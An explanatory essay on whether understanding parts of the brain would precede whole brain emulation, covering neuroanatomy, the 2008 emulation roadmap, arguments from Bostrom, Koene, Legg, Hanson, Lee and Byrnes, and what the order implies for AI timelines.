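# Would understanding the parts of the brain come before emulating a whole one, and what would that mean for AI timelines?

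## What is whole brain emulation, and how does it differ from AI inspired by the brain?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would use a scan of a particular brain's structure to reproduce its workings in a computer model, closely enough that the model behaves as that brain would. Developers of brain-inspired AI would instead work out some of the methods the brain uses, such as how it learns or chooses what to do, and write programs that use the same methods without copying any particular brain. Either approach might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

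Science fiction writers had the idea of emulation early and called it uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned it into a list of engineering requirements. Their roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and researchers in the field still use it as a starting point. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, kept the roadmap's definitions and updated its account of the technology. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

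### Neurons, synapses and the parts of the brain

The brain's basic working unit is the neuron, a cell with a central body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon that carries signals away. Some axons reach a neighbouring cell less than a hair's width away, while others run down the spinal cord. A synapse is the place where a signal passes from one neuron to the next. *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, explains that the first cell releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and attach to receptors on the second. Some neurotransmitters make the receiving cell more active and others make it less active. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them.

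A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and fewer than one billion everywhere else. The total is uncertain because it comes from the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four fixes the average only to between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five women's brains, by the same method, gave an average of 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the older figure, although the lower count came from Lent's own group. The dispute hardly matters for emulation, because synapses outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one. Estimates for the whole brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. The most precise estimate is 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent, but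 it covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex.

Six parts of the brain come up often in arguments about AI. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet, about as thick as two or three stacked dimes, where most of the brain's information processing happens, including perception, language and planning. The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep inside the brain that help start and combine movements. Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor and a shuffling walk, affects them. NINDS mentions only their role in movement, but many neuroscientists think they also help select among actions more generally, which is why AI researchers are interested in them.

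The cerebellum is a wrinkled ball at the back of the head, below the cortex. It coordinates movement, especially learned movement such as playing the piano, and holds most of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume. The hippocampus lies on the inner side of the temporal lobe, roughly level with the ear, and works as a kind of index for storing and retrieving memories. The hypothalamus, the size of a pearl, sits at the base of the brain and regulates waking, hunger, thirst and emotional arousal. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It keeps breathing and heartbeat going, and its upper end controls some reflexes and eye movements.

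### Three routes to general AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three ways of reaching general AI by what each would require. The direct route is machine-learning research that neither copies a brain nor depends on new findings about one. This route produced large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes how they learn. A model starts with random numbers for its internal settings, or weights. It predicts the next word of a text, the training program compares the prediction with the actual next word, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The cycle repeats over text from all over the internet.

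The builders of brain-inspired AI need to know a training procedure that works. They don't measure brains, because people have already produced the text and images they need. They do build large computers, and Eth judged that advanced enough hardware and AI research would be sufficient. The programs are called "neural networks", and *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of neuroscience and AI, credits the brain with giving their designers many useful hints, but Schons finds that they have very little in common with brain tissue.

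Brain-inspired AI reuses the brain's algorithms. Its builders must know what the brain parts they borrow from compute, and by what procedure, well enough to write a program that does the same job. The measurements come from ordinary neuroscience, without scanning a complete brain, and the resulting software can run on conventional computers.

Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's detail AI should copy. According to *Bridging Brains and Machines*, some consider the brain needlessly complex and would copy only its high-level functions, such as reasoning. Randal Koene, who took part in the Oxford workshop, thinks it unrealistic to learn those functions by observing them, and compares the attempt to reverse engineering a computer's processor after watching five hand-picked programs run on it. *Neuromorphic AI*, a short definition on LessWrong, a forum for AI and rationality, uses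 its term more loosely. It covers any AI that takes most of its functionality from the human brain, even if its makers understand the workings only well enough to run them.

Eth says that whole brain emulation requires less conceptual understanding than brain-inspired AI, but a greater understanding of details. The roadmap explicitly assumes that emulation doesn't require a total understanding of the brain. The builders must know how neurons and synapses of every relevant type respond to signals, and they must measure the structure of an entire brain. They must also build software that turns the images into a model, a computer big enough to run it, and a simulated or robotic body with surroundings to act in. The model needs a body and surroundings because people who lose sensory input begin to show mental deficits within days. In Eth's scheme, a model of a generic human brain, true to the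 species but not to any individual, would fall somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation.

Why would a very good imitation of a person not count as an emulation? Sandberg and Bostrom answer with a definition. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output. One rule, f, gives the next state, and another, g, gives the output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer program has a state X and rules F and G. The program *simulates* the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if F is also the same as the brain's rule f when each program state is matched to a brain state. An exact match over long periods can't be achieved, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which makes tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore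 suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce that person's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

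Bostrom calls brain-inspired AI "neuromorphic AI", but engineers also use "neuromorphic" for chips whose circuits imitate the brief electrical spikes of neurons, often to save power. These chips don't come with the brain's algorithms. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories, in a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), counts brain-scale neuromorphic systems among the tools that researchers already have, but describes true brain-inspired algorithms as "right around the corner". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who prefers the term "brain-like AGI", writes in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that he sees no sign that the chips will matter for general AI. The chips could equally well be used for emulation, since the roadmap discusses special hardware as a way to run an emulation faster.

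### A scan and a working model

An emulation requires two things, one of which is a scan of the brain. Researchers usually fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The images have to resolve details of around 5 nanometres because the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across or less. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

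The other ingredient is a working model of neurons, written as equations. Some describe the forward dynamics, the rules by which a neuron turns its present inputs into outputs over milliseconds to seconds. Others describe the update rules, by which neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes to weeks. A model with only forward dynamics could react but not learn, and the roadmap requires an emulation of a human brain to show the full human capacity for learning.

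Whole brain emulation needs a working model of the brain as well as a scan. Electron microscopy shows which neurons connect, but reveals very little about the neurotransmitters and receptors at each synapse, or about the ion channels, the pores in a cell's membrane that determine how readily it fires. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the standard example. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008 that detailed measurements of the cells' electrical behaviour were still missing, probably because such small neurons are hard to work with. They do not count a scan, or even a complete database of a brain's parts and their locations, as an emulation.

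They listed three required capabilities: scanning, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. They left open how much of a neuron's function one could deduce from its picture. Zanichelli and colleagues list recording activity in living brains as a separate capability, because connectivity alone does not reveal firing rates, timing or the properties of synapses.

A working model built without a scan can run, but it doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. Schons mentions a basic model on the scale of the human brain that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. Its size doesn't show whether its connections are right. No one could have copied them from a person, because the largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole.

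### Copying a rhythm and writing one

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters, helps illustrate the difference between emulation and brain-inspired AI. It produces a steady rhythm that drives the muscles of the stomach.

To emulate one lobster's ganglion, a researcher would trace all its cells and the synapses between them, measure the ion channels in each cell, and find out whether each synapse excites or inhibits and how strongly. A computer would then calculate every cell's voltage in steps of a fraction of a millisecond. If the measurements are good, the simulation produces a rhythm that nobody wrote into the program.

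The roadmap names this circuit as one of the few exceptions to the rule that models of neural systems are much simpler than the systems themselves. But decades of work on its wiring and cells, and on computer models of it, have not fully revealed how its rhythm arises, according to passages Byrnes quotes from *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience. According to the same passages, the same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and its composition can change over time. Byrnes did not check the studies behind these passages, but they fit with the roadmap's remark, because researchers can model a circuit closely without being able to explain fully how it works.

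An engineer who only wants a rhythm needs neither, and has to know only that the ganglion's job is to keep a beat. The function sin(2πt/T), where t is the time and T is the length of one beat, rises and falls once per beat, and Byrnes points out that a rhythm takes one line of Python code. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the sine function is at best a simulation, because its rule has nothing in common with the lobster's. It would be useless for finding out how this particular lobster's ganglion responds to a drug.

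The example favors the engineer, because producing a rhythm is a very simple job, and observers could tell what the job was long before they understood the cells. Nobody can state the job of the cortex in one line. Byrnes still expects that job to be intelligible, because if some processing in the neocortex reliably helps an animal predict and act, there must be a reason it helps, and a programmer can use that reason. Byrnes is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. An inborn reaction there might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, and in that case there is no simpler explanation for it.

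Brain research produces both the detailed knowledge that an emulation needs and the understanding of function that a programmer needs, but one may mature before the other. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a high-level understanding of the brain could probably be used to produce AI, which would remove some of the reasons for emulating brains. They added that partial success with emulation could also help AI, for instance if someone efficiently simulated the small circuits and learning rules of the cortex.

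Even if we understand the brain's parts before we can emulate a whole brain, that understanding may not be enough to build general AI. Developing AI directly requires neither understanding the brain nor knowing how to emulate it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes emulation as a separate pathway with its own bottlenecks and notes that forecasters now focus on deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

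## Why would understanding parts of the brain come before emulating all of it?

Some people who have studied whole brain emulation expect the work towards it to lead to general AI first. While researchers are trying to copy a whole brain, they will find out how some of its parts do their jobs, and somebody will put those methods into an AI before anyone finishes the copy. The argument has four premises:

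1. Work towards emulation produces algorithm-level understanding of some parts of the brain, enough for a programmer to reproduce what they do.
2. That understanding, with engineered substitutes for the other parts, is enough to build general AI.
3. Somebody who has the understanding will build the AI.
4. Building it takes less time than finishing the emulation.

If all four are true, brain-inspired general AI arrives before whole brain emulation.

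This conclusion is much stronger than the claim that partial success comes before complete success, which is nearly trivial. A team that has to model a hundred brain regions will almost certainly finish some before the rest. There could be exceptions, such as a scanner that yields no data for the first 95 percent of its development and then scans a complete brain, but research rarely goes like that.

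Partial understanding of the brain has also existed for years without being enough on its own to produce a general AI. In 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, asked leading neuroscientists whether they would understand within ten years how the brain learns from reward. According to his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, they answered that they already had "a pretty good idea how it works".

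So the conclusion depends mostly on the other three premises, and any of them could be false. Understanding some parts won't be enough if the remaining parts are the ones that make people intelligent and engineers have no substitute for them. A law might stop the people who could build the AI, or they might keep their findings secret. Investors might also see no reason to pay for brain-inspired AI when large language models can already do the same work, though Flourish, a company with a reported $500 million in funding, employs neuroscientists to look for the brain's "core algorithm". Even a willing and well-funded team could take so long to turn an algorithm into a working system that the people trying to emulate a whole brain catch up.

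If each of these three premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent.

The argument is also ambiguous about why understanding would come first. Understanding might be a by-product of emulation work, a requirement for it, or just an easier goal that researchers will reach sooner. Different evidence would refute each of these claims.

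### Understanding as a by-product

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, holds the by-product view. In a September 2014 article on several paths to machine intelligence in The Conversation, an online magazine, he wrote that a full understanding of the brain was a very long way off, but that programmers might not need one. Researchers already knew that the brain is a neural network, that it learns by reinforcement and that it handles perception in a hierarchy. Bostrom suggested that they might need to find only a few more basic principles before somebody could build an AI that borrowed some elements from biology.

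Bostrom expected that work on emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", his term for brain-inspired AI, before it produced even a crude emulation. The crude version would give "a distorted human-ish mind", and technology good enough to preserve a person's beliefs and personality would come last. In the same article he says that emulation needs no new deep theoretical breakthrough, so he can't have meant that it requires understanding the brain's parts first.

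Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, calls this idea technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled if work on one tends to bring about the other, so a funder can't simply pick the one it prefers. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, coupling means that people who try to build a brain emulation may get brain-inspired AI. Bostrom thought this was probably bad because brain-inspired AI could succeed even if its makers only partly understood it.

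Bostrom's article doesn't explain how the spillover would happen, but people in the field have described something close to it as one of their aims. Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, describes emulation models as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Zanichelli and colleagues report that many scientists want emulations mainly to understand how perception, memory and decision-making arise from circuits. Others hope for AI systems with an architecture like our own. If researchers are looking for reusable methods, they will probably find some.

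They might still find fewer than they hope, because people can build a working model and learn little from it. An emulated cortex could be as opaque as a large language model. Engineers can read every weight and activation in a language model, but they still can't explain most of how it arrives at its answers.

The comparison is less discouraging than it looks, because engineers know the procedure that trained the language model, and that procedure is what they would need to build another. An emulation that learns must include the brain's counterpart to that procedure, the rules by which its synapses change. A rival could then take an emulated piece of mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it on other data, without knowing why it works. Nobody knows whether this would produce anything useful. If it did, premise 1 would need rewording, because the by-product would be a working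 component instead of an understanding of one, but the rest of the argument could stay the same.

The by-product view would be wrong if a team emulated an animal's brain, including its ability to learn, without producing anything engineers could use elsewhere.

### Understanding as a requirement

Randal Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, has since changed his mind about how much understanding it takes. He told the podcast *Brain Inspired* that he might once have stressed that nobody needs to know everything about the brain. On that view, builders who know how the underlying mechanisms work and can scan enough of them will end up with a working brain. Koene now considers this "a bit naïve", because it assumes that the builders have chosen the right model, collected the right data correctly, and know how to turn that data into the model's parameters.

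All of this needs testing, and testers need something to compare the model with. Suppose a team has built a model of the hippocampus of a man called Steve. Before they can test whether it matches Steve's, they have to test whether it works like a human hippocampus at all, which requires knowing fairly well how a human hippocampus works. Koene keeps a narrower version of the older idea, in which the builders need to understand a great deal about human brains in general but not about Steve's in particular, because the scan supplies what is specific to him.

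Byrnes drew attention to these remarks in August 2021. He agreed, for different reasons, that it is probably infeasible to emulate a brain without first understanding its algorithms well enough to make general AI. Koene's remarks give a good reason to think that anyone emulating a brain will need some understanding of every part they test, but they don't quite establish that this understanding would be enough to build an AI. Testing an emulated hippocampus requires knowing what a healthy one does, which is different from knowing how to make something that does it. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of chess can check that a program makes legal moves, but very few of those people could write a strong chess program.

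An earlier interview shows why the two are easy to confuse. In March 2014, Koene complained to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with acquiring data about structure and neglected "system identification". To identify a system, a researcher chooses a piece of the brain, decides which of its input and output signals matter, and looks for a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. For a computer chip, the signals would be ones and zeros, and the researcher could ignore the chip's heat.

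Koene's main example was Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which uses a mathematical tool called a Volterra expansion. If x is the incoming signal and y the outgoing one, the expansion has the form

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t−a) + Σ Σ k₂(a,b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

The first sum adds the effects of individual past inputs, and the second adds the effects of pairs. Researchers estimate the numbers k from recordings.

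Koene asked, "If we can make a good model of something, is that understanding?" and said that in biology the answer is increasingly yes. That may be fair for a surgeon or someone emulating a brain, because a fitted function can stand in for damaged tissue. Such a model is much less useful to someone designing an AI. The numbers k describe what one piece of tissue does with the signals it normally receives, given what it has already learned. An engineer couldn't learn from them how to build a memory for some other purpose.

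Koene also mentioned a "parallel track" on which companies and hospitals develop replacements for single parts of the brain because patients need them, without waiting for a complete emulation. This is another reason to expect working replacements for some parts before an emulation of the whole brain, but it doesn't show that anyone will understand those parts in the way an AI designer would want.

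The best argument against the view that emulation requires understanding comes from ordinary software. A person can run a program that factors large numbers on any suitable computer without knowing how it works, and running it is far easier than working out its algorithm. Byrnes raised this example himself in 2021, while discussing Koene's remarks. He answered that this works only because engineers know exactly how a processor carries out instructions, and nobody knows neurons that well. Neurons may do subtle things that no one would think to measure without already knowing what the circuit is for, so in practice researchers would need to understand the algorithm to make up for what they don't know about the cells.

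The claim that understanding must come first is about what researchers will manage in practice. A team would prove it wrong by building a mouse emulation that learned as the original mouse did, without knowing what its hippocampus or cortex was computing. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes names as an opponent in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, thinks emulation without such understanding is realistic.

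### Understanding as the easier goal

Byrnes mostly relies on a simpler claim, that emulation is much harder than brain-inspired AI. If this is right, brain-inspired AI could come first even if premise 1 is false and emulation researchers contribute nothing to it, because ordinary neuroscience would supply the understanding.

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes expects the key operating principles of human intelligence to be far easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm's cells might be a side effect of something else, or it might help the worm in a situation that comes up once in five generations, and it is very hard to tell which. Human intelligence is a better target because researchers know what they are trying to explain, such as holding a conversation or inventing a technology.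 He thinks many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries because they mean working out every calculation and how cells carry it out, not just the key principles, and he agrees that this could take that long.

In 2021 Byrnes guessed that emulation was something like 100 years away, "although really who knows". He said he wouldn't rule out brain-inspired general AI within 20 or 30 years, but called his confidence about that "not-terribly-justified".

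Legg had made a version of this argument in a 2009 blog post, when he was working among neuroscientists at University College London. He described the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with layers that handle perception and action over increasingly long periods, a separate system for precisely timed movement, and an underlying system for reinforcement learning. He said the reinforcement learning system uses temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects an earlier forecast of future reward when a later forecast differs from it. Researchers hadn't settled which of several known variants the brain uses, but Legg expected an answer within a year or two.

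Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". He thought that detailed wiring diagrams would not be very enlightening by themselves, and that research on the cortex would be of little use to AI for at least five years. So he proposed leaving the cortex out, and guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce networks powerful enough to fill its role. For the rest of the brain, neuroscience would provide hints. If the brain uses a method, at least one working design includes it, so designers have fewer possibilities to search. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with a 90 percent range from 2018 to 2036.

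This is an early form of premise 2, including the engineered substitutes. Large neural networks now do much of the perception and prediction that Legg wanted from an artificial cortex. But as the substitutes get better, engineers need to learn less from the brain to build an AI. If the substitutes become good enough to do nearly everything, engineers will have reached general AI by the direct route, and the order in which neuroscientists understand brain parts will no longer matter much.

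Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis had similar ideas. In an interview for the Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, he said he had taken a doctorate in neuroscience because he felt "it would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He was interested in the brain's algorithms, not in how cells implement them. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk at the August 2010 summit as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". He and Legg started DeepMind that same year, which is some evidence for premise 3, because they acted on what they thought was useful partial knowledge without waiting for the rest.

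This version of the argument would fail if scanning and modelling the brain turned out to be easier than understanding its parts. The clearest sign would be a complete scan of a human brain, and neuron models that passed every test, before anyone could write a program that learned as the cortex does.

### Are neurons any better than transistors?

In 2012 a participant in an online discussion of AI strategy objected to this line of thought. The participant agreed that researchers will certainly have good models of single neurons before they have an emulation, but argued that engineers had had transistors for decades and still didn't know how to build an AI, and asked why it should be any easier to get from neurons to a mind.

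Another participant gave three reasons. Evolution has shaped neurons, but not transistors, for building intelligence. The brain is also a finished example of how to put neurons together, and designers can take ideas from it. Finally, some of the brain's subsystems are simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to simulate those before they can simulate the whole brain.

The point about evolution is the weakest. Byrnes has suggested that the algorithms behind human intelligence may be a poor fit for neurons that communicate in spikes, and that they run on such neurons only because evolution had nothing else to work with. If so, engineers who start from neurons are at a disadvantage. The point about simpler subsystems is true, but it only repeats that partial success comes first, and a simulated reflex circuit is far from general AI.

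The remaining advantage is that the brain is a finished example, but this helps emulators more directly. They can copy the arrangement of neurons from a scan without knowing why it works, while the designer of a brain-inspired AI has to find out which features of the arrangement matter. So the objection works against the view that good neuron models would be enough for general AI. It fails against someone who expects researchers to discover how the cortex learns, because a learning method is already a way of getting from simple units to complicated abilities.

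### When the order could fail, or nearly tie

The race between emulation and brain-inspired AI would be closest if complete scans of human brains already existed. Researchers now have neither a complete scan nor a working model of a human brain. If they had the scans before anyone understood the brain well enough to build an AI from it, only the model would be missing, and the discovery that let engineers write a brain-inspired AI might also let them run the scans. Byrnes, who described this possibility in 2023, didn't think emulation would win even then, but he thought it might come close to a tie. If the people who made the discovery also kept it secret, they might have emulations for a few years before other general AI existed.

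Byrnes grants that a giant, perfectly secret project could produce an emulation first if it had unlimited time before anyone else built general AI. Premise 3 would then be false, because the only people with the necessary understanding would choose not to use it for AI. It is hard to see how a real project could meet these conditions. It would have to keep its secrets for many years, but anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, and people who left would take the methods with them. Outsiders would gain something just from learning that such copying was possible. The project also couldn't control AI research elsewhere.

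Realistic proposals for emulation save effort by leaving out detail, and researchers have to know something about how the brain works to decide which details to leave out. Premise 1 would be false if someone could scan every atom in a brain and simulate them all, because they could then copy a person without learning anything about how brains work. This is logically possible, but nobody has a practical plan for it.

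A less ambitious copy might also arrive early. A *frozen emulation* has forward dynamics but no update rules, so its makers would not have to discover how the brain learns. It might behave like the original person for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. It would fall short of the roadmap's standard for whole brain emulation, so building one first would not strictly contradict the prediction that understanding comes before emulation. But anyone who would accept a copy that lasted one minute has much less reason to expect understanding to come first.

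Alternatively, the direct route might reach general AI first. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, emulations will probably come in the distant future or after general AI, if they come at all. It also describes current knowledge of how to build neuromorphic systems as very limited. A forecast that general AI will come before emulation therefore lends little support to the four premises, since the experts may expect machine learning to produce it by itself.

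Byrnes thinks emulation might need years more work even after connectomes have been recorded and the brain's algorithms understood, for four possible reasons. One is that the natural way to run those algorithms on a chip may be quite different from the way neurons run them. AI developers could use the version that suits the chip, but anyone emulating a person would have to translate that person's existing memories into the new format, and might lose some of them.

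Emulation could also be delayed if researchers spend a long time understanding most of the brain's parts but not all of them. AI developers could fill the gaps with their own components, as Legg proposed to do with the cortex. People emulating a brain couldn't, because an invented component would not be part of the person they were copying. This reason is no stronger than premise 2, because it depends on the invented components working.

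The scans might also have left something out. Some researchers think that neurons store memories mostly through changes in which genes are active, and a connectome doesn't record those changes. Byrnes believes this theory is wrong but considers a much weaker version possible. If even the weaker version were true, the delay could be serious, because scanning destroys the brain and researchers would have to start again with another person's.

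Finally, an adult brain has spent decades adapting to one body, and it might cope badly with a simulated one. Byrnes gives this less weight, because people adjust to paralysis and the removal of glands.

All four reasons would delay only the emulation. A brain-inspired AI would face its own delays, because engineers who knew how the cortex learns would still have to write the program, find hardware that runs it fast enough and train it. Premise 4 is true only if they can do all of that before anyone finishes the emulation.

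## Can a brain be emulated without being understood?

If researchers could copy a brain without learning how its parts work, emulation might arrive before brain-inspired AI. The economist Robin Hanson considers such copying realistic. In January 2011 he debated it with the journalist Timothy Lee, who saw no reason to think it would ever happen. Others have since brought much more biology into the debate, but they still disagree about whether anyone can tell which details of a brain cell matter without knowing what the cell's circuit is for.

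### Hanson's argument from signals

A signal processor is anything, such as a radio or an ear, that engineers or evolution have shaped to maintain a particular relation between inputs and outputs. Like any physical object, it has an enormous number of *degrees of freedom*, meaning quantities that can vary independently, and only a few of them carry the signal. If the rest could easily disturb those few, the output would depend on heat, knocks and stray chemicals as well as on the input, and the device would work badly. Hanson therefore argued in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011) that a good signal processor must decouple its signals, meaning keep them largely independent of everything else going on inside it.

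Over millions of years, evolution has selected brains for processing signals, so Hanson expects only a few variables in a brain cell to carry its signals. For each type of cell, researchers would need to find those variables and learn how incoming signals change them and how they produce outgoing ones. A scan would then show which cells a particular brain contains and how they connect, and nobody would have to know what any circuit was for. Hanson adds that a brain's signal processing is the sum of its cells' signal processing, so anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the brain with proportionally more resources (*Age of Em*, quoted in Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*). He expects us to understand the cells this well "within a millennium at the most", which is long enough for something else to come first.

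As evidence, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. These devices do most of what an ear does without simulating its tissue in detail or reproducing its behaviour exactly. He expected artificial eyes to follow soon. He also noted that brains keep working after a blow to the head, and even when full of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. People on moderate doses can still do most jobs. Hanson wanted to know whether emulations could replace human workers, and for that purpose a copy that behaved like a mildly drugged person would be good enough.

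The evidence from drugs shows that a working brain can tolerate a disturbance, but this doesn't mean a model can leave a mechanism out.

### Lee's reply

One computer can emulate another because engineers wrote a specification for the original. Programmers can see from it that they must reproduce whether a memory cell holds a one or a zero, but can ignore the cell's exact voltage. Lee pointed out in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011) that nobody wrote a specification for the brain. Anyone who models it has to guess which details to leave out, and Lee expected the resulting errors to grow as they do in weather forecasts.

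Hanson's argument was partly an answer to this. Weather, unlike the brain, was never selected to process signals, so there is no reason for its large-scale behaviour to be independent of small disturbances. The argument gives a good reason to think that a fairly short list of relevant variables exists for the brain, but it doesn't supply the list. Researchers still have to discover those variables for each cell type, whereas a computer engineer can look up the equivalent for a computer.

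Lee was right about artificial ears. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound waves into electrical signals, and they built a new device that did the same job differently, rather than scanning a natural ear and copying it. The artificial ear is therefore a better example of brain-inspired engineering than of emulation. Lee also thought that Hanson had changed his position, because finding the brain's key signals and what it does with them would require understanding the brain in some detail (*Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, 2011). Hanson replied that he meant only decent models of each cell type, and that researchers already had pretty good ones for some types.

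Lee also compared the problem to protein folding, but that comparison is less convincing now. He argued that knowing all the parts of a system doesn't guarantee that anyone can compute what it will do, and that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. By 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold was predicting many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. But AlphaFold learned from known structures instead of simulating the forces between atoms, so its success also gives little support to Hanson's plan of building upwards from the parts.

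In a comment under his reply, Lee predicted that strong AI, if it ever came, would be built by people who understood at a high level how the brain works and rewrote it as conventional software.

### How far down the details go

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom use the term *non-organicism* for the assumption that builders need to understand only the brain's components and their interactions. They give the example of a brain that combines an object's features into one concept by making groups of neurons oscillate together. A correct model of the neurons would produce the oscillation even if its builders didn't know it mattered.

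This works only if the brain has what the roadmap calls *scale separation*, a level of detail below which events matter only through a few summary quantities. A laser has scale separation, so physicists can predict how its beam grows and fades without following each atom. Predicting the large-scale flow of a turbulent fluid, however, requires simulating the small-scale flow too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain lacked scale separation. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants put the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemicals inside each part of a cell. Two thought that an emulation might have to include the states of individual protein complexes, at least at first.

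Like Koene, they accept that builders need some functional understanding of the brain to test an emulation, and they add that it also helps them recognise which data are relevant.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues against non-organicism in *Everything and More* (2022). A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and other neuromodulators, chemicals that can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm, they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can also put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without altering the connectome. Mandelbaum concludes that we must either describe the mind by functions found below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below, or accept a biological theory of consciousness. In the first case, builders would have much more to learn and copy. In the second, experiences depend on the brain's own chemistry, so a computer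 model wouldn't have any. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no motives, and perhaps no beliefs.

Neuromodulators show that a wiring diagram isn't enough, but they are a weaker objection to the roadmap, which also considers models with ion channels, chemical concentrations and proteins. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, builders who model smaller parts need far more data and computing power but usually less understanding, because basic mechanics is simpler than the function of a brain area. The extra detail would therefore delay emulation without making it depend on knowing what the cortex computes, which is the kind of understanding that would help an AI designer. As for motives, a model that reproduced all the signals that make a person get up and go to work would make its simulated body do the same, whether or not it felt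 anything.

### Why Byrnes expects blind copying to fail

Byrnes compares the code that the two approaches would produce. If nobody understood the brain, the code would be an immense list of numbered neurons, giving each one's properties and the types of synapse that join it to other neurons on the list. If researchers had reverse engineered the brain, the code would look like a complicated machine-learning project, with readable learning algorithms and variables called things like "value function". In that case, the scan would supply the huge tables of numbers that hold one person's memories and habits. Both approaches start with a human connectome, and Byrnes wants one made either way. But he doubts that anyone could get the list of neurons to work, and supports this with eight examples, including the lobster's stomach circuit and the unfinished attempts to emulate the roundworm.

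During breastfeeding, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions join these neurons. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others needed about twenty years to explain how they synchronize, even though the cells are unusually easy to experiment on and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. In the model Leng's group produced in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. A programmer who only wanted the effect could reproduce it in one line of code, as with the lobster's rhythm.

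Some cells also respond to events from hours earlier. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food. Byrnes cites Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), who found two molecular changes in the cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. These changes probably store a record of the taste until the sickness arrives. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of data from these cells.

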